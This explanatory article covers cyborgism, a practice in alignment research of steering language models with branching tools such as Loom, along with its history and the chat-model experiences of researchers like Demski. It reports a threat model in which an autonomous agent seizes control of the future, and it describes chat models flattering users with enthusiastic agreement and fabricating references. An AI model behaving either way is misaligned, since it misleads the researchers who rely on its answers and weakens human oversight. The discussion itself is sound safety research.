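# Cyborgism: Methods for Coupling Human Thinking with Language Models in Alignment Research

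## What it means to couple human thinking with a language model

Cyborgism is a research practice in which a person combines their own thinking with a language model's output while supplying all the goals and steering. It comes from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher Janus set it out in *Cyborgism* (2023), a long post on the forum LessWrong. The person, called the operator, reads the model's text in short stretches, discards most of it and continues from the part worth keeping. Most of the literature consists of forum posts and first-person testimony, which offer mainly arguments and reports of experience, with few measurements.

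### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating this process produces sentences and eventually pages.

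Because the model draws tokens at random, two runs from the same starting text usually produce different continuations, meaning the text generated from that point on. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, drew attention to the possibility of generating several continuations from one point and keeping them as a tree, which is known as branching. Branching works better at points where the probability is spread over many tokens, because the branches can differ and still make sense. Where the model puts more than 99 percent of the probability on a single token, forcing a different one tends to produce nonsense.

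Most programs let the user reshape the probabilities before the draw through a setting called temperature. The model's raw output is a score s for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of about 67 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 this rises to 87 percent, and the text becomes more predictable. At T = 2 it falls to 51 percent, and unlikely tokens appear more often. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introductory guide to cyborgism, puts the best range at 0.5 to just above 1 and describes most text above 1.5 as gibberish.

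During a session, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, as of May 2023 the window held 2,048 tokens in GPT-3, up to 32,000 in GPT-4 and 100,000 in Anthropic's Claude. Models of the GPT-3 type did not explicitly distinguish between words the person typed and words the model had generated. An uncorrected mistake therefore serves as evidence of what sort of document this is and makes further mistakes more likely. The operator's edits also serve as evidence, so even small ones can have a large effect on the text that follows.

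The model learns its probabilities when developers train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which developers have not yet trained to be helpful. Given the question "What is the capital of Kenya?", a base model may produce "Nairobi" or a second quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are common. People who work with base models learn to write the opening of a document in which the text they want would naturally come next.

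Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which answers as an assistant in a conversation. Developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want, and often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. A chat model still generates text token by token, but it assigns most of the probability to text that expresses one persona, that of a helpful assistant.

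### Who does the steering

Any use of a chatbot mixes human and machine text, so the definition of a cyborg needs to be more specific. *Cyborgism* starts from the idea that thinking is a path of many small steps. In an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, the system's own preferences nudge this path at critical points. Each nudge is weak, but they all push in the same direction, and together they lead the thinking to the outcome the agent prefers. On this account, a base model has no such preferences. Its text is highly structured but not aimed at any particular outcome, because training rewarded only accurate prediction.

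A cyborg is a system in which some steps come from the person and some from the model, while the thinking is "coordinated entirely by human preferences". How much each side writes does not matter. In an appendix to the post, Janus reports writing very little by hand and exerting most of the control through curation, which means choosing among the model's continuations.

This kind of control requires practice and good tools. The post compares prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball's motion obeys strict laws, but where it will stop becomes harder to predict the further it rolls. The operator therefore has to intervene often and needs a sense of where the text is likely to go. For this reason, the post gives a more practical definition, in which the operator uses specialised tools, has deep intuitions about the model's behaviour and can predict it to some extent.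 Its standard example of such a tool is Loom, an interface that Janus built for generating text as a tree.

The definition is hard to apply. One commenter on the post said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the combined system. Another, who liked the proposal, thought it false to say without conditions that the human does the steering, because characters in generated text sometimes pursue their own goals and the operator may go along with them. Dupuis had partly conceded this in the post, which lists formalising agency as an open task, since otherwise the line between a cyborg and a disguised agent depends on the good judgement of the people building the system.

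### Four weaknesses, read as strengths

*Cyborgism* gives four reasons why base models made poor substitutes for human researchers. It then argues that each one is an asset once a person makes up for what the model lacks.

Base models most obviously lack goal-directedness. A goal-directed process returns to its course after a disturbance, but a slight change of wording can send a base model's text in a completely different direction. This makes a specific result hard to get, but it also lets an operator take any line of thought in any direction, without an agent's preferences pulling it back.

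Language models also have poor long-term coherence. Early material drops out of the context window, errors lead to more errors, and the text gets caught in loops. The corresponding strength is that an operator can delete the context and get text uninfluenced by the previous attempt, whereas someone who has worked on a problem for a month can hardly think about it as if for the first time. An operator can also save a fruitful context and reuse it later, which people can't do with a productive state of mind.

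A base model is also poorly grounded in reality. It cannot determine today's date, or whether the document is a news report or a novel, unless the prompt makes this clear. But a model without a fixed situation can generate text for a very wide range of characters, and will continue from false or even impossible premises. According to the post, ChatGPT was much more hesitant about unlikely hypotheticals.

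Of the weaknesses that the post recasts as strengths, high variance is the most convincing case, because the reasoning is close to arithmetic. A company with a mass-market product has to worry about the model's worst answers, but a researcher looking for ideas can keep the best one and discard the rest. Sampling repeatedly wouldn't help if the model gave the same mediocre answer each time. But if one continuation in twenty is good and the draws are independent, the chance of getting at least one good continuation in N draws is 1 − 0.95^N, which is about 23 percent for five draws, 64 percent for twenty and over 99 percent for a hundred.

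The calculation assumes that the operator recognises the good continuation and has the patience to read the others. *The Compleat Cybornaut* helps show where this assumption fails by distinguishing domains that are friendly to variance from domains that are hostile to it. An unplanned turn can still serve a story, but one false claim can spoil the argument of a scientific paper and condition the model to keep producing bad science. The guide places technical alignment research mostly on the hostile side, with some room for variance in surveying literature or choosing a method. It adds that the less an operator knows about a subject, the harder it is to write the opening prompt and to catch fabrications in the reply. The four pairings are generalisations from long use of GPT-3 and related models, and no experiment supports them.

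### A small example

Suppose a researcher wants objections to her draft proposal, in which one language model checks another's answers and flags the dishonest ones. She uses a base model to generate a comment section for the draft, as Janus describes doing for unpublished drafts. She formats the draft as a forum post, adds a heading for comments and starts the first comment with "My worry about the checker is that". Then she has the model generate five continuations, each a paragraph long.

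One continuation turns into praise, another changes the subject to copyright law, a third cites an experiment at a named university, and a fourth is a complaint about the cost of running two models. The fifth gives the objection that two models that learned from the same text will tend to miss the same errors, so the checker will pass the ones that matter most.

She looks for the experiment, finds no record of it and discards that branch. The complaint about cost is fair, but she is asking whether the scheme would work at all, so she keeps the fifth continuation. Its last sentence is about a different proposal, so she deletes that sentence, types "One could test this by" and generates eight more continuations. Seven are vague. The eighth describes an experiment she could run, which is to plant errors known to fool the first model and count how many the checker catches.

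The model produced the objection, the test and the digression on copyright, which was no worse a continuation of the page than the others. Only the researcher knew what the exercise was for, remembered where the argument had got to, and could check the cited experiment against outside evidence. She kept parts of two of the thirteen continuations, a fairly ordinary rate for this way of working. Janus reports generating fewer than five per step on average but sometimes more than a hundred, with the next branching point usually no more than a paragraph away.

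Janus used the method to argue over alignment ideas with simulated researchers, explore framings and draft forum posts from outlines. Janus reported that GPT-3 was still too weak to be of massive direct help, and valued the sessions mainly for what Janus learned from them about language models.

### The case against automated research assistants

The obvious alternative is to build an AI that does some or all of the research by itself. OpenAI had recently published an alignment plan that relied heavily on this, with people shifting to supervision. *Cyborgism* compares the idea to the first automobiles, whose designers replaced a carriage's horse with an engine. The post makes two arguments against this approach.

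The more serious argument starts from the post's assumption that a powerful autonomous agent will eventually take control of the future away from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. GPT-3 fell short of such an agent in the same ways it fell short of a human researcher, so fixing those shortcomings to build a better assistant also helps build the dangerous agent. Until they are fixed, the assistant is useful only for narrow tasks. By the time it is good enough to transform research, a dangerous agent is probably close behind, which leaves little time to benefit from the assistant.

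The other argument is that fine-tuning and RLHF narrow the vast range of concepts and styles that a skilled operator can reach by prompting a base model. They also push the model towards goal-directed behaviour, so the user gets everything through the filter of a single character's preferences and biases. As evidence for the narrowing, the post mostly invites readers to try both kinds of model. It does not deny that RLHF has advantages, but points out that OpenAI had to prevent embarrassing output from a public product, while a handful of alignment researchers working in private did not. One commenter objected that a model that by default produces "men are doctors; women are nurses" has a flawed picture of the world, which a researcher should also want repaired.

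In Dupuis's view, building a less ambitious machine would do little to avoid the danger. *Cyborgism* uses a classification from Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators*. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further instruction. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle only answers questions. The genie needs every skill that the agent needs, and differs only in stopping afterwards. A good oracle needs the same four missing pieces: it has to aim at the correct answer, break a question into parts without losing track, know the present state of the world and avoid mistakes. Dupuis therefore objects that research into oracles is research into agents, but leaves open whether a finished oracle would be safe.

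Whether a person consults a language model as an oracle or works with it as a cyborg, they read its text and decide what to do with it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* distinguishes the two by when the person intervenes. An oracle's user receives a finished answer, after any selection has happened out of sight, while a cyborg's operator redirects the text as the model generates it.

One commenter on *Cyborgism* thought all this correction would take too much time, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Another commenter, who found the proposal promising, explained that if a machine can do a fraction p of the work instantly, the largest possible speed-up is 1 / (1 − p). Delegating half the work at most doubles the pace, and delegating nine tenths makes it at most ten times faster. A method that requires a person at every paragraph keeps p low. The first commenter would have been very surprised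 to see research go even 50 percent faster. The guide also acknowledges that without good tools and workflows, a person with a base model might be considerably less productive than an agent.

The post also acknowledges that it is hard to make a tool more useful without making it more agentic. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or aiming system, but only up to a limit set by wind and vibration. Improving it further requires a computer that steers. There is a similar temptation to make cyborg tools more agentic, because every session leaves a record of a human making good choices, and someone will want to train a model on it. A related worry is that the tools would also speed up work on making AI more capable, which Dupuis thought was the weakest part of the plan.

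Both arguments are about the models of 2022 and 2023, namely GPT-3 and its variants and the first versions of ChatGPT. The first included a forecast that assistants would be only marginally useful until shortly before they became dangerous. Agents in 2026 do research that no 2023 system could do, so the claim about usefulness should be reassessed. The second argument depends on having a base model worth using, and the guide said in 2023 that developers might release fewer of the best ones.

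### How the practice developed

The practice predates the name "cyborgism". In the summer of 2020, Janus learned about GPT-3 and began exploring it in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. Janus was soon spending hours a day there, having dropped the game's format to let the model write mostly without interruption, stepping in to retry or make small edits. Janus saved good alternative branches in linked documents, then in a canvas application, and later wrote a web program that could show up to a dozen continuations side by side. After getting direct access to GPT-3, Janus created Loom. The intensive period lasted only about six months.

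In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell described a branching interface for fiction writers and called for tools that would let people couple their imagination to AI. Three of their five testers reported a new sense of creative freedom. They also noticed that an interface that made text easy to generate but hard to edit left its users passive, an early sign that how much a person contributes depends on the tool's design.

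Janus then set out a theory of language models in the essay *Simulators*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published on 2 September 2022. Janus argued that a model like GPT is a simulator, a system that generates many possible texts and characters without being any one of them, rather than an agent, genie or oracle. ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards and made the assistant persona the form of language model the public knew best. Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the word "cyborgism", and in February 2023 the post by Dupuis and Janus turned the habits of a few enthusiasts into a research agenda, with a Discord server open to anyone.

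AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers work in teams under a research lead, was one of two training programmes that took up cyborgism in 2023. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* announced the camp for 4 March to 18 June. Dupuis led a cyborgism team there with eleven participants. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023), the team ran six projects and used Loom with code-davinci-002, a base model from the GPT-3 family. GPT-4 wrote most of the team's summary, so it is weak evidence of what the projects achieved. *The Compleat Cybornaut* appeared on 19 May, while the camp was still running, and drew on the team's experience. By then the team was passing text from the base model to a chat version of GPT-4 for refinement.

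That summer, Janus and Dupuis both became mentors at MATS, a mentorship programme in Berkeley for new AI safety researchers. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) lists them among five new mentors, in a cohort of 15 mentors and 60 scholars. The programme's workshops included one on exploring base models with Loom.

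## Steering a base model through a tree of continuations

The operator steers a base model by repeatedly generating several continuations, keeping one and editing it, as in the example of the draft proposal. Janus's program Loom stores every continuation, including the rejected ones, so the operator can return to any earlier point and try a different continuation. The evidence for the method is mainly software documentation and users' own reports.

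### Writing the opening

A researcher who asks a base model why an AI system might behave well only when someone is testing it will rarely get a useful answer. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, base models respond poorly to short questions and instructions, and tend to repeat themselves, ask further questions or change the subject. They stay coherent more reliably when the prompt contains an example of the behaviour the user wants, and one author had particular success with dialogue.

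The researcher therefore has to choose what kind of document to open with. Janus's usual forms include stories, comment threads, instruction manuals and collections of quotations. A manual for auditors could open with a title, a short table of contents and the heading "Signs that a system has recognised a test". A comment thread could start below a post claiming that no system could recognise a test. The model will probably continue the manual with procedures and the thread with objections, so the choice of form determines much of what she gets.

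Small details of wording matter too. According to the guide, people leak information through word choice and rhythm in ways they hardly notice, which is one reason to have a model help write the prompt. Janus also reuses passages from earlier trees, any of which can open a new session, with or without changes.

Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two sources of variety in the continuations. The same opening may fit several situations (interpretational multiplicity), and a single situation may develop in several ways (dynamic multiplicity). If a draft proposal mentions "the overseer" without saying whether it is a person or a program, some continuations will assume a person and others a program. The researcher then knows that her draft is ambiguous without a human reader having to point it out.

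### Generating and reading

Loom treats each stretch of text as a node in a tree. A node's children are alternative continuations of it, and are siblings of one another. In the public version, which socketteer documents in *loom*, one keystroke generates N children of the current node. The read mode shows the branch from the opening to the current node as continuous text. The tree view shows the nodes as a diagram in which the operator can expand, collapse, move and edit them. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian that also has a pane with the full text of the current node and its siblings, so the operator can compare them.

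In AI Dungeon, each retry took 15 seconds, and Janus learned that GPT-3's first attempt was typically far worse than what came up after enough retries. Janus's own web program replaced the retries by showing the continuations together. The writing improved so sharply that Janus was at times almost convinced that the game's makers had upgraded the model. They hadn't, but Janus was now choosing from more candidates, and perhaps choosing better.

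### Token probabilities and the block multiverse

Loom also shows the operator the probabilities from which it samples each token, and it can colour the text according to the model's scores. The operator can select a token, step through the alternatives the model might have produced, and substitute one.

*First Cloth* (2026), a web page about the first test of a Loom-type tool named coloom, gives numbers from one such fork. On 9 June 2026, coloom sent the opening "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," to gpt-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4. The output lists log-probabilities, which are natural logarithms of probabilities, so −1.88 corresponds to e^−1.88, or about 15 percent.

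| Next token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as (outside the top five) | −3.78 | 2.3% |

The run produced two continuations. One began with "working" and became a romance between a woman and a machine. The other began with "as" and became a stranger story, in which a loom grows into a computer while an old woman is left more and more alone. Tokens sampled later also contributed to the difference. This was still a good place to branch, because the five most probable tokens together account for only 36 percent of the probability, which leaves many plausible ways to go on.

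Reynolds and McDonell propose a rule called adaptive branching for finding such places automatically. The program samples different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each. The three most probable tokens in the table would together just reach a threshold of 30 percent. If a single token has a probability of 99 percent, the program would normally start only one branch.

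Loom's block multiverse view extends the display from single tokens to many short sequences. The operator writes a prompt, opens the view and clicks "Propagate". The program then draws a block for each probable next token, followed by blocks for the tokens that could come after it. A block's size represents the probability of the whole sequence up to that point, which is the product of the probabilities along the way:

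P(t₁, t₂) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁)

If "together" had a probability of 40 percent after "working", its block would take up 0.153 × 0.40, or about 6 percent, of the whole. Clicking on "working" makes the block for "working" fill the view, which divides the size of everything inside it by 0.153, so "together" then takes up 40 percent. Socketteer calls this zoom renormalising. The operator can then propagate again from the new starting point.

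The operator can also enter an existing continuation, and the program colours its blocks black. A researcher could enter a sentence from her own draft and look for the token where the probability drops sharply. Her argument may depart there from what the model predicts, or she may just have used an odd word. The view is practical only for short stretches of text, because with five alternatives at each step, ten tokens allow almost ten million sequences.

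### Choosing, pruning and going back

Choosing between continuations controls anything that differs between them, including their quality and any facts that the prompt left open. In the thread about testing, one continuation might make the first commenter a security engineer and another might make her a philosopher. If the researcher picks the engineer, the rest of the thread will probably mention attackers and logs, even though the researcher wrote nothing about them.

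If a continuation goes wrong halfway through, she can split the node at that point and generate again from the good half. She can also save an edited version of the text as a sibling node, which keeps the original for comparison.

Pruning means deleting or setting aside branches that the operator doesn't want to continue. The model receives only the text on the current branch, up to the limit of its context window, so rejected siblings don't affect what it writes next. A mistake left on the branch does, even if the operator has noticed it and decided to ignore it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes pruning as implicit conditioning because the operator's choice determines the text from which the model continues, even though she adds no words of her own.

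Trees soon grow too large to navigate one node at a time. Reynolds and McDonell added search, bookmarks, chapters and tags, and a function they call hoisting, which treats a chosen node as the root and hides everything outside its subtree. Because their testers kept copying good passages into a separate text file, Reynolds and McDonell also built notes that stay available from anywhere in the tree. They allowed a node to have several parents, so separate branches could lead to the same ending.

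Proponents of cyborgism considered people better than the models of the time at merging interesting parts of two branches into one. A researcher who finds an objection on one branch and a suitable experiment on another still has to write the passage that connects them.

A long document can exceed the model's context window. Loom lets the operator attach hidden memory to a node, which the model receives along with the visible page. The operator can use it to keep a definition or an assumption available after the original passage has dropped out of the window. Reynolds and McDonell's five testers, who were writing fiction, found coherence over long stretches surprisingly easy to maintain through curation, since the current situation in a story usually implies much of its past. But a technical argument may depend on a condition stated forty pages earlier that nothing on the current page implies.

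### Janus's own sessions

Janus generates from under five to over a hundred continuations per step, according to the appendix to *Cyborgism*. The number varies so much because Janus keeps generating until some continuation is good enough. Janus calls this manual iterative rejection sampling, after the statistical technique of drawing candidates and discarding those that fail a test.

Janus's largest connected tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300. About 97% of the pages are outside that branch, although Janus may well have valued some of them too. Janus made few handwritten insertions, and most were fragments, such as the first half of a sentence or a single word. Janus almost always used the base models davinci and code-davinci-002. Janus rarely starts with a fixed product in mind and expects any purpose to change along the way.

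An episode from 2020 shows how selection can work over a long session. A character in a generated fight scene began to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together. Janus branched the story and had another character ask about the device, and a later branch contained its operating manual, which included interface concepts and principles for the operator. Janus had not chosen the manual format. Soon afterwards, Janus built the real Loom, but Janus had already wanted a branching interface and had been favouring continuations that touched on the problem. The episode suggests that selection can clarify a half-formed idea, but it is no reason to credit the model with inventing Loom.

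All of this is one person's testimony, mostly about six intensive months. *CoAuthor* (2022), by contrast, is a dataset of 1,445 writing sessions in which 63 writers worked with four instances of GPT-3, and other researchers can use it to count what the writers did. Janus's appendix gives round figures and no comparable log. But the *CoAuthor* sessions were ordinary assisted writing, so they can't confirm or refute what Janus reports about large trees.

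### The arithmetic of selection

In a session with 20 branch points and 5 continuations of 100 tokens at each, the model generates 20 × 5 × 100 = 10,000 tokens, and the operator keeps 2,000. A choice among five equally likely options carries log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty choices therefore carry at most 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. They carry less if the operator tends to take the first option, or if the five continuations are effectively the same.

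Forty-six bits are enough to single out one path among 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, but they are a small part of the information in the finished text. If each of its 2,000 tokens carried only three bits, the text would contain 6,000 bits, and the operator's choices would account for less than 1 percent of them. This fits Janus's remark that the operator can constrain any variable, but only so much at once. *good ai samples*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, applies the same kind of measure to the selection of images and text. It counts a sample as uninformative if the prompt could replace it without loss.

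Bits measure the operator's control but not the quality of the result. To estimate the gain in quality, suppose the quality of continuations is normally distributed and the operator always recognises the best one. The table gives the average quality of the best of N continuations, in standard deviations above the mean.

| N | Tokens to read at each branch point | Average position of the best | Bits per choice |
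|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.16 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.87 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.51 | 6.64 |

Generating 100 continuations instead of 5 takes twenty times as much work but only slightly more than doubles the gain. It is therefore sensible to generate only a few by default and reserve large batches for points where much depends on the next paragraph.

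Choosing repeatedly among short continuations improves a text more than choosing once among complete texts, for the same amount of reading. An operator who generates five complete texts of 2,000 tokens and keeps the best also reads 10,000 tokens. Suppose the quality of a text is the sum of the quality of its 20 parts, which vary independently with a standard deviation of one unit, and the best of five samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of five for each part then raises the total by 20 × 1.16, or about 23 units. The quality of a complete text has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 units, so choosing the best of five complete texts raises it by 1.16 × 4.5, or about 5 units, which is less than a quarter as much.

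The assumptions favour the method, because the quality of an argument is not the sum of the quality of its paragraphs. A paragraph that looks excellent may lead to a dead end five paragraphs later. The operator often discovers that a choice was bad only after building on it, which is a good reason to store the whole tree.

### Choosing the settings

N can vary within a tree. The cyborgism team at AI Safety Camp tried 5 to 10 continuations near the start, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three a few levels down. When a promising branch became dull, they could raise N or the temperature to get more variety. For base models, the guide's temperature range of 0.5 to just above 1 is a reasonable start, though low values may produce more repetition. Users of the chat version of GPT-4 in Loom typically went up to 1.2 or 1.3 because its continuations otherwise varied little.

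Shorter steps give the operator more control but can cost more. In the example above, steps of 10 tokens would require 200 choices to produce the same length of text. The operator would still read 10,000 generated tokens, but her choices could carry up to 464 bits of information. However, each request to a model provider sends the entire branch again. With an opening of 500 tokens, 20 steps of 100 tokens use 29,000 input tokens, while 200 steps of 10 tokens use 299,000. Unless the provider stores the repeated part, the input for the shorter steps costs about ten times as much. Ten tokens also rarely show where a thought is going. Janus's limit of about a paragraph leaves room for a claim and lets the operator catch it before much else depends on it.

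Writing by hand is worthwhile when the operator knows what should come next and the model is unlikely to produce it. When she doesn't know, sampling works better. In the *First Cloth* example, "as" had a probability of 2.3 percent, so sampling it would take about 44 attempts on average. Typing it takes two keystrokes and supplies 5.5 bits, more than two choices among five options would. Janus also avoids long insertions because many sessions are in styles that Janus finds hard to write without spoiling them. Half a sentence often gives enough direction while leaving the style to the model.

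### How sessions go wrong

Drift is the gradual movement of the text away from the opening. Generated passages tend to differ in tone from human ones, and the difference grows as each passage becomes context for the next. Janus's early historical simulations soon slid into surrealism, science fiction and horror. In research, a term may change its meaning, the commenters may begin to agree about everything, or the thread may turn to the nature of consciousness. Comparing the latest paragraph with the opening every few steps helps the user notice drift, which they can correct by going back to the last node that was still on the subject.

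Loops are easier to spot because the same phrase returns, or a whole exchange repeats with slight changes. Each repetition makes another more probable, because it is evidence that the document is repetitive. The probability display can show a loop forming, as token after token approaches certainty in a passage that should have many possible continuations. Raising the temperature may break the loop, but the repeated text stays in the context and can restart it, so deleting that text is safer.

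Errors are more dangerous because a page can contain one and still read well. Suppose 4 percent of the continuations an operator keeps contain a false claim. After 20 steps, the chance that the text has no false claims is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 percent. If she catches three out of four, the rate falls to 1 percent and the chance of a text without false claims rises to 82 percent. The real odds are probably worse, since an error that stays in the context makes further errors more likely. Typical signs of errors are a citation that nobody can find, a number that changes between paragraphs, and a later passage that treats an earlier guess as established.

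The operator can also make the results worse by choosing continuations for style over truth. The table of gains assumed perfect judgement. If her ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is r times the figure in the table. At r = 0.5, the best of 100 yields 1.25 standard deviations, only slightly more than a perfect judge gets from 5. If she responds only to elegant prose, and elegance is unrelated to truth, r is zero and generating more continuations won't make the chosen one truer. Where fluent passages are more often wrong, r is negative and generating more makes the result worse. A warning sign is that she can explain what she likes about a passage but can't name a claim in it that she has checked. She can protect herself by discarding continuations with false or uncheckable claims before she compares the prose of the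 rest. This is harder to keep up after long immersion in generated text.

A group at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, addresses a similar problem with a tool it calls a conceptual multiverse. Its tree branches on the decisions behind an answer to an open-ended question, while Loom's branches on the wording. The user can see and change those decisions, and the group wants them to be checkable against the standards of the relevant field, because otherwise "persuasive outputs can mask unprincipled process". Loom has no such check, and its tree records which words the operator chose but not her reasons.

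### Models and tools in 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn davinci, one of Janus's two usual models. *First Cloth* shows that gpt-4-base was still running for at least one user in June 2026, but it may not be generally available. In 2023, a commenter on *The Compleat Cybornaut* said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to have promised researchers access, and wondered whether the company was granting it.

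A researcher without special access can use a base model whose weights are public. Socketteer's instructions cover running a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, a Meta base model with 8 billion parameters, on the user's own computer. The software also accepts other models in the same file format from the repository Hugging Face, so the choice depends largely on hardware. A local model costs almost nothing per continuation, and no company can withdraw it. But Llama 3 8B is much smaller than GPT-3 and was trained on different data, so an operator used to GPT-3 will probably have to relearn how the model behaves.

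Guide Labs released a more unusual option, *Steerling-8B* (2026), on 23 February 2026. The company says users can strengthen or suppress particular concepts while the model generates, without retraining it, and can trace any generated passage to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to the training data. *Cyborgism* had proposed a similar approach in 2023, which was to find the hidden variables that affect the text and give the operator direct control of them. If Steerling's controls work as claimed, an operator could turn down a concept that keeps pulling the text off course instead of rejecting one continuation after another.

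The guide predicted in 2023 that users would converge on a single open-source successor to Loom. Several small projects exist instead, and it is hard to tell how well their developers maintain them. Socketteer describes the original Loom as under active development, unstable and poorly documented. Its instructions for Llama 3 must date from April 2024 or later, because Meta released that model in April 2024. The separate online manual, also titled *loom*, covers an alpha release that saves data only on the user's machine, so it is sensible to export valuable trees.

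The Obsidian version, celeste's *Loom* (2023), has the clearest record of upkeep. It first appeared on 3 May 2023, and its download page lists 59 versions and 6,302 downloads. Nine of those downloads came in the latest week counted, which suggests it has few users. vgel's *logitloom* (2025) explores trees of individual tokens on both base and chat models, so it is closer to the block multiverse view than to paragraph-by-paragraph writing. vgel built and released it within a few days in May 2025. An iOS app, also called *Loom*, applies branching to conversations with chat models and was still in development when its developer advertised a beta version.

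Coloom is the newest of these tools. Its developer planned it with one Claude model and had another build the part that handles generation and storage. Coloom records who or what produced each node, along with the token probabilities, and exports the whole tree as a file. If researchers published these files, outsiders could measure how often an operator branches, edits and goes back. So far, the only published record for coloom is one test with four nodes.

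## Working through a research question with a chat model

Most researchers now use chat models, which they control differently from base models. The operator can say what she wants without having to imitate a document in which it would appear. But a chat model's answers vary much less than a base model's continuations, so she gains less by choosing among them. She steers mainly by deciding what to ask, what to leave out and when to start again. The evidence consists of users' accounts, many only a few sentences long, and toolmakers' descriptions of their own tools.

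### What Demski found missing

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) compared using Anthropic's Claude for programming with using it for his own field, the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. He could keep pointing out faults in its code until the code worked, but when he discussed alignment with it, he got "garbage". This puzzled him because both tasks consist of translating ordinary language into something formal, either a program or a set of axioms.

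By default, Claude and GPT-4 agreed enthusiastically with whatever he wrote and summarised his points back to him, without adding new insight or useful criticism. When Claude's answers included structured reasoning, it was usually wrong, "based more on vibes than logic". Most references on niche topics were fabricated, and he often couldn't tell until he searched for them. Claude also kept bringing up Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, as the solution to whatever problem he raised.

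Demski thought part of the explanation might be that there is less training data for mathematical philosophy, and part that the subject is harder. In a footnote he added that models help beginners more than experts, so he may have been observing only that he is a better alignment researcher than programmer.

Demski argued that developers should make models more useful for safety research than for research that makes AI more capable, and should treat this as a safety measure in its own right. He mainly proposed pairing alignment researchers with engineers. The researchers would highlight a faulty passage, choose or write a correction, and preview the resulting change to the model before accepting it. He wanted these researchers to have an approach to alignment other than automating alignment research, so that the project would have other work to speed up. One commenter objected that people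 planning data centres would also like an AI that collaborates on complex topics. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mostly improve help with safety research, but he conceded that another of his ideas, teaching models to use proof-checking software, was closer to a general advance in AI capability.

Another commenter asked to see Demski's prompt. Demski answered that he typed many pages of loose thoughts, pressed enter now and then, skimmed or ignored the replies, and went on typing. The commenter had never had success with long conversations, but got good results on "nebulous technical questions" by asking a single question, then rephrasing and resampling it several times. Some of what Demski found lacking in the models may therefore have resulted from how he used them.

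### What has changed since 2024

Demski wrote about the subject again a year later in *Anti slop interventions* (2025), where "slop" means text that is plausible but wrong. He thought models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming truthful. His experience so far suggested that reasoning models, which generate lengthy working before they answer, were not reversing this, though many people had expected them to. He also described models as fluent where good feedback is available and poor at extrapolating beyond it. That would help explain his puzzle of the year before, since bad code often fails within seconds, while the flaws in an alignment argument can go unnoticed for months.

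A critic in the same discussion replied that models produce slop because they are weak, so reducing slop means building stronger AI in general. If the critic is right, models should get better at helping with theory as they get better at everything else. On Demski's account, their help should improve first where someone can check the work quickly.

The accounts from 2026 fit Demski's version slightly better, though there are few of them. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who can now ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a question and get a first experimental answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing. The March 2026 forum thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* concerns the mathematical theory of goals, decisions and agency, which is close to Demski's own work. One respondent there reported that Claude Code ran simple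 empirical tests well but had "mediocre taste", and still regarded it as mostly an improved search engine for other purposes.

Chat models have made more progress in mathematics. In *Large Language Models in Math*, written in August 2026, the mathematician Pixton (2026) reports fairly frequent use for a variety of tasks, but warns that their usefulness varies greatly between people and problems. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from the MATS programme about conflicts between a person's present and future selves, acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics. The post is theoretical work of roughly the kind for which Demski found Claude useless. None of these accounts shows whether models have become equally good at judging which concepts are worth formalising. Models released after March may do better than the ones in the thread.

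### An order of work

The following order of steps is practical advice. Nobody appears to have tested it against other orders, but each step addresses a problem that users have reported.

The operator begins by writing down her own view, with a rough probability and her main reason, so that she can later check whether the session changed her view. She keeps these notes in a file outside the conversation, because a chat model tends to agree with any opinion in its context.

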